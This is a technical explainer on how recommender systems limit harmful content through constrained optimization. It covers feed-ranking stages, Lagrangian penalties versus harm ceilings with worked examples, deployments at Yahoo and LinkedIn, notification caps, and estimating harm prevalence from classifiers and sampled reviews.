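# Constrained optimization for harm avoidance in deployed recommender systems

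## How a feed is ranked and where limits can enter

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person, and in what order, from a collection too large to look through. On YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and X, it produces the feed, the scrolling list of posts or videos that appears when a user opens the app. Most large platforms order the feed mainly by predicted engagement, meaning estimates of how likely the user is to click, like, reply, share or keep watching. These systems also apply limits. Some bar certain items from the feed, others push an item down when a classifier (a model that sorts content into categories) rates it as probably harmful, and others stop one author or theme from filling the screen. Constrained optimization is the branch of mathematics that deals with this kind of problem, maximizing one quantity while keeping others within bounds.

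The limits have different purposes. Limits against harm protect people from damage that content may do to them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), the record of a workshop with representatives of seven large platforms, gives the example of diet videos, which may be fine for many viewers but can hurt someone with an eating disorder whose feed contains many of them. Integrity limits target spam, deception and other abuse of the platform. Facebook found in 2019 that administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American audiences, and that their main tactic was to repost copied content with high engagement rates. Such posts may not harm the people who read them. Wellbeing limits concern how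 a person fares more generally, which is hard to influence. When Instagram tested hiding like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2% and general wellbeing did not change.

### One request, from candidates to feed

A request is easiest to follow on X because the platform publishes its ranking code. The documentation for the May 2026 version describes the stages (X, 2026). The company added the working weights on 13 August, as Antipov (2026) reported in the Russian trade press article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*.

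**Retrieval.** No platform can run its full ranking model on every post for every user, so the system first collects a short list of candidates. On X, one component holds recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. Another searches the rest of the platform by converting the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, then fetching the posts whose numbers best match the user's. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that the short list held about 1,700 posts in the 2025 version of the code. A limit can enter at this stage, because a post that is never retrieved cannot appear in the feed. Meta, for example, excludes posts flagged for breaking its rules from the inventory it uses to build the Facebook feed.

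**Eligibility checks.** Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted, and posts containing muted keywords. These are hard limits, so the filter removes a blocked author's post however engaging it is. An eligibility filter for harmful content works the same way, keeping an item out of recommendations but leaving it on the platform.

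**Prediction.** For each remaining post, a model estimates the probability of many user actions. X's May documentation lists fifteen, including a like, a reply, a repost, a click, a block, a mute and a report. Facebook uses more than 100 prediction models, some of which estimate things other than engagement, such as whether the user would call a post "worth your time" in a survey or whether a post is problematic and should get less distribution. Any limit that relies on such an estimate inherits its errors and its definitions, which outsiders often cannot inspect. In X's 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer found labels such as "spam" and "low quality" that came from the company's language model, Grok, but the code did not define either term.

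**The value function.** The system now has to turn many predictions into one number per post. The usual method is a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ · P(a | u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the item, and a ranges over the possible actions. P(a | u, i) is the predicted probability that this user takes that action on this item, and wₐ is the weight the company gives that action. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of X's August code, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report.

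Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.1% chance of copying the link. Those terms contribute 0.05, 0.05 and 0.02, for a total of 0.12. If the predicted chance that the user will report the post is 1 in 2,000, that term subtracts 0.117, leaving 0.003. The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not the number of likes or reports a post has received, so the claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), which circulated widely after the release, is wrong. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large for the prediction to affect the order.

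The value function is the second main place for a limit, because a company can add a term for predicted harm and give it a negative weight. The weight on reports already works like this, with the user's own objection standing in for harm. Companies adjust such weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted of the formula that Twitter (now X) released in 2023. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the code from early December 2026, reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72, while the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. Because a weight matters only relative to the other weights, the penalty for "not interested" became smaller when measured in likes, falling from about 86 to about 79.

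**Re-ordering.** X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so a limit on the whole list, such as how often one author appears, has to act after the sum. In the August code, an author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. Another step balances score against similarity to keep near-duplicates from appearing together at the top. Facebook also makes it less likely that several posts from the same page or group appear in a row.

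**Final checks.** X then selects the 50 best posts but shows only 35, because a visibility check after ranking may allow a post, cover it with a warning or drop it. The check is stricter for strangers: 26 of its rules don't apply to authors the user follows. Some of these rules rely on spam classifiers that X has tuned to catch as much as possible, even though this causes more false alarms, and a false alarm harms the user more when it hides a post from an account they chose to follow. X adds advertisements last and, by default, regroups the posts so that ads appear only beside content it rates as safe for brands, a limit that protects advertisers.

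### Four meanings of "maximize"

People often say that a platform "maximizes engagement", which can mean several things. Cunningham and colleagues define the terms more precisely. *Engagement* is an action a user takes on an item, including time spent watching or reading it. *Retention* is a user's active choice to use the platform, which companies track through daily or monthly active users. A *quality* metric is a score for an item that is the same for every viewer and has a clear good or bad direction, such as a spam score or a rating for informativeness. *User controls* are settings that directly change what a person will see, such as "follow", "block", "see less like this" or a switch to chronological order. Under these definitions, a like is engagement and not a control, because other users can see it and it does not directly set what appears next.

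The same authors distinguish four levels at which a company can pursue any of these quantities.

| Level | What the company tries to raise | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Overall figures that a team or the whole firm takes as its target | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that break policy |
| Holdout goal | The gap, usually over 6 to 12 months, between users who got a team's changes and a holdout group that did not | Change in active users, impressions or quality |
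| Launch criterion | The effect of one new feature in a test of one or two weeks | Change in clicks, impressions or quality |
| Term in the score | The number attached to each item when the system ranks it | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

The levels can conflict. In 2012 YouTube switched from ranking for clicks alone to ranking for a mix of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run, so a launch criterion based only on clicks would have blocked a change that served the company's own goal. Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that leadership would generally give up significant engagement for a small gain in retention. The company therefore uses a score made up mostly of engagement to increase retention. Finding the engagement weights that best do this is an unsolved statistical problem. Experiments have to be large and long,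 so companies can try only a few combinations, and past usage data mix the effect of the weights with differences between users.

Limits can also be set at any of the four levels. A company can set a target for the share of views that go to harmful content, refuse to launch a feature that raises that share, lower the score of each suspect item, or leave the matter to users. On most platforms, though, only a few percent of users touch any ranking control besides following. Defaults matter far more. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people turned on the setting that hides like counts when it was off by default, while 35% left it on when it was on by default.

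### Why platforms rank by engagement

The main evidence comes from experiments in which a company gives some users a roughly chronological feed and compares them with everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues collect the public results. In a Facebook test reported in 2018, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In 2020, experiments lowered time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and a 2022 paper reported that they saw about 38% fewer posts per day than other users.

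These effects are large by industry standards, but they do not isolate the effect of engagement ranking. The comparison group had the full production system, which used many terms besides predicted engagement, including quality scores. The "chronological" feeds usually kept some quality filters and diversity rules. The experiments also measured only viewers, so they could not show what happens when everyone's feed changes and people begin to post differently.

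The figures are also old, and later work on X is less uniform. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an audit with recruited users, again found that people used the platform more and engaged more on the algorithmic timeline. They were no more satisfied with it, giving it an average rating of 3.21, compared with 3.23 for the chronological timeline. In a newer field experiment, summarised in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), researchers randomly assigned active users to one feed or the other for seven weeks. Moving people from the chronological to the algorithmic feed raised their engagement, but moving people the other way had no comparable effect. This may be partly because users kept following accounts they had added while on the algorithmic feed, so it still influenced what they saw on the chronological one. The finding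 that ranking raises engagement has held up, but it is much less certain how much a platform would lose today by switching ranking off.

### Why engagement alone is not enough

Many workshop participants reported that predicted engagement and quality scores often conflict, and that the effect is large enough to be an important problem in ranking. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that as content approaches the line of what Facebook allows, "people will engage with it more on average", even when they say afterwards that they did not like it. In an internal Facebook analysis from 2019, items with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scale. In another from 2020, posts that users had rated "bad for the world" were more common among posts with very high reach, and those rated "good for the world" were less common. Participants thought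 the pattern was stronger for political and health content, and for posts that spread through long chains of resharing.

Academic studies show a similar pattern, although they measure tone more than quality. A 2021 meta-analysis found that each additional moral-emotional word made a Twitter message 12% more likely to be shared. Another 2021 study, of Facebook and Twitter posts, found that people shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own.

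In the 2020 experiments, the chronological feed raised the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Users in Twitter's chronological group also saw "marginally abusive" posts at a rate about 8% higher. These results seem to contradict the claim that engagement ranking favours bad content. The likely explanation is that the experiments removed the quality terms together with the engagement terms, so they compared a chronological feed with one that the companies had already corrected. They are therefore weak evidence of what pure engagement ranking would do.

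Looking only at the posts people saw does not settle whether engagement and quality conflict either. Suppose a feed shows an item whenever the sum of its engagement and quality scores passes a threshold. An item with low predicted engagement then appears only if its quality is high, so the two will look opposed among the items shown even if they are unrelated across all available items. This objection applies to the internal analyses to varying degrees, and much of the remaining evidence is the recollection of people who worked on these systems. Still, there is a good deal of this testimony, it comes from several competing companies, and it fits those companies' decisions to give quality substantial weight and accept some loss of short-run engagement.

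Participants generally believed that many of these quality terms improve retention, because clickbait and spam win clicks but drive people away over time. A company that cares only about retention therefore has reason to limit such content. Cunningham distinguishes it from "sensitive" content, such as nudity, hate speech and partisan speech, which often attracts users and keeps them coming back. Predicting retention more accurately will not limit sensitive content, and may well lead the system to recommend more of it. A platform that wants less of it has to add a separate limit and accept some loss of use.

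## Constraints, penalties and the price that links them

A company can limit engaging but harmful content in its recommender system with a constraint or a penalty. Under a constraint, the system looks for the most engaging feed whose expected harm does not exceed a set ceiling. Under a penalty, it subtracts a fixed amount from an item's score for each unit of predicted harm, and the company accepts whatever total harm results. Lagrangian duality, a standard tool of optimization theory, connects the two. For a given ceiling, it yields a penalty per unit of harm that leads to nearly the same feed. This penalty is called a price because it measures about how much engagement is lost for each unit the ceiling is lowered.

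### From a ceiling to a score

Suppose the system has to fill k slots for one visit. Let eᵢ be the engagement it expects from showing item i, measured here in minutes of watching, and let hᵢ be the probability that showing the item produces a harmful view. Both are model estimates and can be wrong. The company's problem is

maximize Σ eᵢ subject to Σ hᵢ ≤ ε

where both sums run over the items in the list and ε is the harm budget. Adding probabilities gives an expected count, so a budget of 0.12 for a three-item list allows 4% of views to be harmful on average.

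Lagrange's method moves the constraint into the objective. For a multiplier λ of zero or more, the Lagrangian is

L(list, λ) = Σ eᵢ − λ(Σ hᵢ − ε) = Σ (eᵢ − λhᵢ) + λε

The last term is the same for every list, so for a given λ, the best list consists of the k items with the highest values of eᵢ − λhᵢ. This turns a condition on the whole list into a deduction from each item's score, which the system can compute without knowing what else will appear. In the value function, λ is one more negative weight, like the one X puts on reports.

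The multiplier λ is measured in minutes of engagement per expected harmful view. At λ = 25, the system replaces an item with one whose chance of harm is 10 percentage points lower only if the swap loses less than 2.5 minutes of engagement. Economists call λ a shadow price because, at the right value, it also shows how much engagement the company would gain by loosening the ceiling slightly.

Suppose a list with engagement E* and harm H* maximizes E − λH for some penalty λ ≥ 0. Then any other list, with engagement E and harm H, satisfies E* − λH* ≥ E − λH, which rearranges to E* − E ≥ λ(H* − H). If the other list is no more harmful, the right-hand side is at least zero, so the other list cannot be more engaging. Every penalty thus produces the most engaging list for some harm budget, though perhaps not the budget the company intended. The converse is false, because for some budgets no penalty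 produces the best list.

### Six items and three slots

A small example shows how this happens. The system has three slots, a budget of 0.12 expected harmful views, and six candidates.

| Item | Expected minutes | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.20 |
| B | 9 | 0.02 |
| C | 8 | 0.10 |
| D | 7 | 0.01 |
| E | 5.5 | 0 |
| F | 5 | 0 |

Ranking by engagement alone gives ABC. As λ rises, the riskier items lose score faster and drop out.

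| λ | List | Minutes | Expected harmful views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11.1 | ABC | 27 | 0.32 |
| 11.1 to 20 | ABD | 26 | 0.23 |
| 20 to 25 | BCD | 24 | 0.13 |
| 25 to 200 | BDE | 21.5 | 0.03 |
| above 200 | DEF | 17.5 | 0.01 |

Each switch happens where two items tie. C yields one more minute than D but also 0.09 more expected harm, so D overtakes C at 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11.1. C overtakes A at 20, and E overtakes C at 25.

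The most engaging single list within the budget is BCE, with 22.5 minutes and exactly 0.12 expected harmful views. It does not appear in the table because no value of λ selects it. BCE wins only if C and E both score above D, but C does so only when λ is below 11.1 and E only when λ is above 150. A company that tries different penalties will see harm jump from 0.13, just over budget, to 0.03, far under it.

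The system can do better than BCE if the budget applies to the average over many visits. Showing BCD on 90% of visits and BDE on 10% gives averages of 23.75 minutes and 0.9 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.12 harm. On a graph of minutes against harm, this mixture lies on the line between BDE and BCD, and BCE lies 1.25 minutes below that line.

The Lagrangian L can be used to prove that no policy within the budget achieves more than 23.75 minutes of engagement. For any such policy, the term λ(Σ hᵢ − ε) is zero or negative, so L is at least as large as the policy's engagement. The highest value of L at a given λ is therefore an upper bound on what the company can achieve. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes this bound. Here that λ is 25, where BCD and BDE tie and the bound is 23.75. If the company loosened the budget from 0.12 to 0.13, the system could show BCD every time and gain 0.25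 minutes, which equals λ times the increase in the budget (25 × 0.01).

### When a penalty and a ceiling agree

With a budget of 0.32 or more, the ceiling has no effect and the right λ is zero. If the budget equals the harm of a list in the table, such as 0.13, any λ in that row's range picks the same list as the ceiling. For budgets in between, λ and the ceiling give the same result only if the company accepts meeting the budget on average over visits and the system splits the tied visits in the right proportion. This matters less on a large platform, where candidates differ from visit to visit and few visits tie at the critical λ. In the example, every visit has the same candidates, so all visits tie at once.

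However, a limit on the average is a weaker guarantee. In the mixture above, 90% of visits exceed 0.12. A platform can also keep its average within the limit while a few people receive most of the harmful views, so some companies limit harmful views separately for the most exposed users.

A company that wants the ceiling to hold for every list has to search among whole lists. In *Equity by Design?*, Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026) study a related problem in which a marketplace guarantees each seller a minimum of exposure. They note that choosing whole items under such guarantees is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. They also found that the guarantee barely reduced the relevance of users' recommendations when each user received one, but reduced it by 15 to 25% when each received ten. These were offline experiments on seller exposure, so the percentages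 don't carry over to harm, but the results show that a test with one slot can badly understate how much a limit reduces relevance in a full feed.

The per-item score also depends on harm and engagement being additive across the list. Ten diet videos in a row may do more harm than the sum of their separate estimates. *Constrained Multi-Slot Optimization for Ranking Recommendations* (Basu, Saha and Chatterjee, 2016) treats the case in which items in different slots affect each other, which makes the problem quadratic, and solves it approximately.

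### When the supply of content changes

Suppose a breaking story makes item A more engaging, so it is worth 12 minutes instead of 10. The table compares a fixed penalty and a ceiling with two other common kinds of limit.

| Limit | Before: list, minutes, harm | After: list, minutes, harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, λ = 25 | BCD 90%, BDE 10%; 23.75; 0.12 | ABD; 28; 0.23 |
| Ceiling of 0.12 on average | BCD 90%, BDE 10%; 23.75; 0.12 | ABD 45%, BDE 55%; 24.4; 0.12 |
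| Ceiling of 0.12 on every list | BCE; 22.5; 0.12 | BCE; 22.5; 0.12 |
| Hard rule: no item above 0.05 | BDE; 21.5; 0.03 | BDE; 21.5; 0.03 |
| Strict priority: least harm first | DEF; 17.5; 0.01 | DEF; 17.5; 0.01 |

Under the fixed penalty, A's score rises to 7 and it enters every list, so expected harm nearly doubles even though nobody at the company has changed a setting. Under the average ceiling, harm stays at 0.12, but the price has to rise from 25 to 32.5. The fixed penalty is like a carbon tax, which sets the cost of emissions, and the ceiling is like a cap, which sets the amount.

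A ceiling is less attractive when content becomes safer. Suppose A is back at 10 minutes and the maker of C edits it, cutting its probability of harm to 0.05. With λ fixed at 25, the system shows BCD on every visit and harm falls to 0.08. Under the average ceiling, λ drops to about 15.8 and the system shows A again on roughly a fifth of visits, which brings harm back to 0.12. The company gains less than a minute per visit, and users get none of the reduction in harm. A company can avoid this by tightening the ceiling as content improves or by setting a minimum for λ.

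A hard rule amounts to an infinite penalty above a threshold and no penalty below it. That suits cases such as illegal material, but it doesn't limit total expected harm. Fifty items, each with a 0.04 probability of harm, would all fall below the 0.05 threshold but together produce two expected harmful views. A small error in h can also change whether an item near the threshold is allowed, while having no effect on other items.

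A strict priority ordering compares lists on one criterion first and uses the next only to break ties, so it cannot accept a small loss on the first criterion in exchange for a large gain on the second. Putting harm first gives DEF, which has four fewer predicted minutes than BDE and 0.02 fewer expected harmful views, a loss of 200 minutes per harmful view avoided. Putting engagement first would give ABC, and the harm criterion would have no effect because predicted minutes seldom tie.

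### Finding the price

The company usually knows the ceiling it wants and has to find λ. The basic rule raises the price when harm is over budget and lowers it otherwise:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(H − ε))

H is the expected harm of the list that the current λ produces, and η is a step size. Increasing λ lowers the upper bound described above when H exceeds ε and raises it when H is below ε, so the rule solves the dual problem.

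In the original example, suppose λ starts at 0 and η = 10. ABC is 0.20 over budget, so λ rises by 2 per visit. Once λ passes 20, the system shows BCD, which is only 0.01 over, and the rise slows to 0.1 per visit. Just above 25, the system shows BDE, which is 0.09 under, and λ falls by 0.9. It then takes nine visits with BCD to bring λ back above 25, so the rule reaches the 90/10 mixture by itself. A larger step moves λ to the right region sooner but overshoots. With η = 100, one visit with BDE would cut λ by 9, enough to bring back ABD.

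With a single constraint, a company can search for the price directly. *The Power of Linear Programming in Sponsored Listings Ranking* (2024), which reports a field experiment with paid listings, doubles a trial price until the constraint holds, then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the answer. *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems* (2026) adjusts the price within a single list. Its recommender generates items one at a time and updates λ along the way by multiplying it by a positive factor, which keeps it from going negative. Companies can also search for weights through live experiments, as YouTube does automatically.

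### From click shaping to trillion-variable programs

The method entered recommender systems through research at Yahoo. In *Click shaping to optimize multiple objectives*, Agarwal, Chen and colleagues (2011) observed that a click on a portal's front page only starts a visit, and that the time and revenue that follow also matter. They called choosing links with both in mind "click shaping", and wrote the competing objectives as constraints. Their solution produced one plan for each of a few user segments. The follow-up, *Personalized click shaping through lagrangian duality for online recommendation* (2012), solved the dual problem instead and used its prices (the Lagrange multipliers) to compute a plan for each user at serving time. In experiments on a large real data set, this performed significantly better than the segmented version and balanced the objectives equally well.

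Duality makes the problem smaller. Solving it directly requires a value for every pair of user and item, and the solution doesn't cover users who join later. The dual requires only one price for each constraint that users share, and those prices also apply to new users.

LinkedIn put the method into production on its homepage. *Constrained Optimization for Homepage Relevance* (Agarwal, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015) describes a prominent slot that showed one of several promotional widgets, such as an invitation to import an address book or endorse a colleague's skills. Hand-written rules had previously ranked the widgets in the same order for everyone, and the address-book import often came first, even for people who had ignored it before. The team first asked managers how much a click on each widget was worth relative to the others. The managers found it easier to say how much traffic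 each widget should get, so the team maximized clicks subject to minimum levels of traffic. This is a practical argument for constraints over penalties, since people may be able to name an acceptable level of something without being able to say how much it is worth relative to other goals.

To find the prices, the team drew 100 random samples of 300 observations each, solved the problem on every sample and averaged the results. When a user arrived, the system used the prices to compute a probability for each widget, then picked one at random according to those probabilities. In a live test in March 2014, the version with minimums for both impressions and clicks had a click rate 51.3% higher than that of the priority rules.

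The live system did not meet all its constraints, although it had met them in offline replays. One widget that was due 7% of impressions received 2.4%. The optimization had not accounted for widgets that often had nothing to display, or for a separate rule that limited how often a user saw the same widget. Another version, with minimums for impressions only, gave the most heavily promoted widget plenty of impressions, but mainly by showing it to people who rarely clicked on anything, and the widget's click rate fell by 13%. Agarwal and colleagues fixed this by adding minimums for clicks. An optimizer will satisfy a constraint in whatever way loses the least engagement, so the constraint has to be on the quantity the company cares about.

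A feed has many slots, and the position of an item matters. Shah, Soni and Chevalier (2017), in *Online Ranking with Constraints*, extend the approach to whole rankings. They learn the prices from an initial share of sessions, add them to the score of each item in each position, and then find the best assignment of items to positions. They prove that the result comes close to the best achievable in hindsight if sessions arrive in random order and the predictions are accurate. A change in the content supply breaks the random-order assumption, so they relearn the prices when this happens.

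LinkedIn later built general solvers for such problems. In *ECLIPSE* (2020), Basu, Ghoting and colleagues describe one that handles a trillion decision variables, and their largest case took under 12 hours. These are linear programs, problems in which the objective and all constraints are weighted sums. The solver repeats a short cycle:

1. It takes the current prices and works out the best plan for each user separately, so many machines can share the work.
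2. It adds up how far the combined plans exceed or fall short of each shared limit.
3. It adjusts each price accordingly and sends the new prices back to the machines.

The final prices then go to the live system.

In the six-item example, the answer jumps from BCD to BDE as λ passes 25, and λ alone does not determine how to split visits between the two lists. To avoid such jumps, Basu and colleagues add a small quadratic term to the objective, which makes the shift from one list to the other gradual. If the term is small enough, the solution is still optimal for the original problem.

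Recent work at LinkedIn addresses the need to solve these programs repeatedly. Scores and eligibility change, so systems re-solve their programs daily, weekly or whenever a model changes, according to the *DuaLip-GPU Technical Report* (Dexter, Rahmattalabi and colleagues, 2026). In *Large-Scale Regularized Matching on GPU Clusters*, Rahmattalabi, Dexter and colleagues (2026) note that a small change in the data can produce a very different plan, which disrupts the systems that depend on it. A larger quadratic term limits how far the plan can move between runs but makes it somewhat less accurate. On synthetic data of realistic size, their solver ran about nine times faster on a single graphics processor than its predecessor.

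### Predicting a price for each request

A single set of prices makes the constraints hold on average, but making them hold for each person requires a separate set for each person, which a platform has little time to compute. *Scaling up Ranking under Constraints for Live Recommendations* (Tkachenko, Dhaouadi and Jedidi, 2022) puts the limit at about 50 milliseconds, beyond which users start to notice a delay. General solvers are usually too slow for that, and a specialized solver had failed on problems with more than 500 items and five constraints.

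One solution is to predict each user's price, λ. The system solves the dual problem offline for a sample of users and stores each user's λ. For a new user, it finds the ten most similar users in the sample and averages their prices, giving closer matches more weight. It then adds the price term to every item's score and sorts the items. Sorting is enough if moving down the list reduces an item's engagement and its contribution to the constraint by the same factor. Otherwise, the system needs a slower matching step.

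The first test used film ratings, with requirements such as giving each of four themes at least 10% of the exposure in a list of 50. Predicted prices satisfied the constraints nearly as often as exact ones, and met the time limit even for lists of 1,000 items. Using one average price for everybody did worse. In a second test, on news articles, the average price did just as well as predicted prices, but there were only six users. Differences in the predicted value of the recommendations were small and mostly not statistically significant. The tests were offline and the constraints concerned variety and recency, so the results show that the method is fast enough, but not that it would limit harm.

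Tkachenko and colleagues also show that the solved value of λ may not be enough to select a ranking that meets the constraint. In one of their four-item examples, a ranking that meets the constraint and one that violates it receive the same total score. They suggest multiplying the solved value by a factor slightly above 1, such as 1.0001, so that the compliant ranking wins such ties.

### Limits on notification volume

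The systems from Yahoo and LinkedIn described so far constrain traffic and other business quantities, but none caps views of harmful posts. Their closest counterpart to a wellbeing limit concerns notifications and emails. Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, explains that sending more of them can raise engagement sharply in the short term but gives users a poor experience in the long term. *Email Volume Optimization at LinkedIn* (2016) adds that an overwhelming number of messages makes each one less effective and harms the company's reputation. Basu and colleagues' optimization program for LinkedIn therefore maximizes visits subject to a cap on total messages, a minimum number of clicks, and a cap on how many people switch messages off.

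*A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (2022), also from LinkedIn, derives the decision rule for a simpler version with a cap on total sends and a minimum number of clicks. The system sends a notification if

ΔF + κ₁ · P(click) > κ₂

ΔF is how much sending the notification raises the probability that the user will visit, for example within the next 24 hours. The multiplier κ₁ corresponds to the minimum on clicks, and κ₂ to the cap on sends. The price of a send, κ₂, is the same for every user, so notifications go where they have the most effect. In LinkedIn's data, ΔF grew with the time since the last notification, so the rule also spaces notifications out.

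Measuring the effect of a message in this way can make it possible to limit messages with little loss of engagement. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram used to choose notifications by how likely people were to click on them. When it switched to sending those that changed behaviour most, it sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement. Many of the earlier notifications had evidently gone to people who would have opened the app anyway.

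A shared price does not limit how many messages any one user receives, so a user who responds strongly to each message may receive a great many. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, therefore includes caps for each user, and for each user on each channel, in a general formulation of the problem. *TIM* (2024) describes a system at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou that gives every user a fixed daily quota and discourages bunching with a penalty on the squared number of messages in each time slot. Two messages count as four if they fall in the same slot, but only as two if they fall in separate slots.

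*Should I send this notification?* (2022) also combines a hard daily cap on notifications with a learned policy that decides whether to send each one. Some of its experiments raised the cap because a person following a breaking event may want many notifications that day and far fewer on others. With the higher cap, protecting users from too many notifications depended more on the accuracy of the learned policy's predictions.

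## How harm and wellbeing are measured

In the previous section, we assumed that hᵢ, the probability that showing an item produces a harmful view, was known. In practice a platform has to estimate it, and a ceiling on harm limits only the harm that the estimate captures. Companies use five main instruments.

| Instrument | What goes in | What comes out | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy classifier | Features of an item and the account that posted it | A score for every item | False alarms and misses |
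| Human-rated sample | Randomly chosen views, which reviewers judge against the rules | Share of views that break the rules | Reviewers' mistakes, changes in the rules, chance |
| User-level survey | People's memory of a recent period | Share of people who report an experience | Faulty memory, no link to a particular item |
| Item-level survey | Answers about randomly chosen items | Ratings, and a model that predicts them for other items | Wording, non-response, weak predictions |
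| Negative feedback | Reports, hides and "not interested" taps | Counts, or a predicted probability for each item | Few users, coordinated reporting |

### Classifiers and rare harms

A policy classifier learns from items that people have labelled as breaking or following a rule. It can score every item before ranking, so it is the usual source of hᵢ. Its errors matter more than they first appear to because harmful views are rare.

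Suppose 1,000 of a million views (0.1%) are harmful. A classifier with 90% recall catches 900 of them. If it also has a 1% false-positive rate, it wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless views, or 9,990. Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged views are then harmful, so the classifier's precision is 8.3%.

A platform that removed everything flagged would remove about eleven harmless views for each harmful one. A penalty can make better use of the same classifier if the classifier's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 8% of items scored 0.08 are harmful. In the example, each flagged view would get an h of 0.083 and each unflagged view about 0.0001, which adds up to the correct total of 1,000 harmful views. If the system treated every flag as certain harm, it would count 10,890 harmful views and tighten the limit on mostly harmless material. Some scores cannot be used directly in a harm budget.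 *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) notes that one score YouTube uses in its own measurements runs from 0 to 1 but is not a probability.

Companies can raise precision by acting only on very high scores, but they then miss more harmful content. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports enforcement precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. To reach 91% precision in the example without losing recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 harmless views.

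Published accuracy figures depend heavily on the denominator the company uses. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted in a quarter. That is compatible with roughly one removal in eleven being a mistake, because most posts are never candidates for removal. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) states that automated systems were the first to detect over 96% of the videos YouTube removed in early 2025. That percentage excludes violating videos that went undetected.

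If the platform in the example removed all the flagged views, 100 harmful ones would remain, and the classifier would count none of them. The company needs another way to find out what its classifier misses.

### Estimating prevalence from samples

Platforms usually measure harm by having people rate a sample of views, then estimating prevalence, the share of all views that go to harmful content. YouTube publishes a prevalence figure called the violative view rate, which Google's *Transparency Report* defines as the proportion of views that go to videos breaking YouTube's rules, excluding spam. Google counts views because the number or speed of removals can be misleading. For example, two videos may both be removed within 24 hours, one after 100 views and the other after a million.

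A simple random sample would contain very few violations, so YouTube samples riskier videos more heavily. Barnett, a statistician whom Google paid to review the method, describes four steps:

1. A classifier that casts a wide net scores each video, and YouTube sorts views into four risk groups by score. A fifth group holds views of videos without a score, such as very recent uploads.
2. Each day, YouTube draws random views from every group, thousands in all, and trained reviewers judge the videos against the rules.
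3. It multiplies each group's violation rate by the group's share of all views, and adds up the results.
4. It uses the rates from the past 90 days to decide how many views to draw from each group next, so that the sampling error is as small as possible.

Barnett illustrates this with a hypothetical day. The last column multiplies the second and third.

| Risk group | Share of views | Violation rate | Views sampled | Contribution to overall rate |
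|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 0.04 points |
| Low | 10% | 0.5% | 828 | 0.05 points |
| Middle | 5% | 1% | 584 | 0.05 points |
| High | 1% | 5% | 256 | 0.05 points |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.01 points |
| All views | 100% | 0.2% | 4,000 | 0.2 points |

A fifth of the violating views are in the group that the classifier rates safest, so reviewers have to check that group too. The classifier affects only how many views they check in each group. If the classifier gets worse, the estimate may become noisier, but not systematically too low.

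The estimate for a single day has a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points, compared with about 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size. Even 0.054 points is more than a quarter of the rate, so a company that adjusted its harm penalty to each day's estimate would mostly be reacting to chance. Over three months, the margin of error is about 0.01 points.

The most recent figure for violating views on YouTube, from Google's December 2025 report, is around 0.1% of all views. The rate was 0.18% in early 2021. YouTube put it at 0.63% to 0.72% for late 2017, according to the NZ Herald, which also reported that the company would not disclose the total number of violating views. Google acknowledges that 0.1% is still a very large number of views on a platform of YouTube's size.

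Larger samples don't correct for reviewers' mistakes. Barnett called the sampling method sound, but did not evaluate the quality of the ratings or the classifier, and had no access to the underlying data. The violative view rate also depends on what the rules prohibit. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that the rate rose slightly when YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025. A low rate also doesn't rule out harmful videos that stay just within the rules.

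Better reviewing can raise a platform's measured prevalence of harmful content. At the end of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed to changes in how it trained reviewers and organized their work. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gives the same explanation for an earlier rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook. Under a fixed ceiling on prevalence, the ranking system would have had to become stricter each time, even if users were seeing the same content as before.

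### Language models as raters

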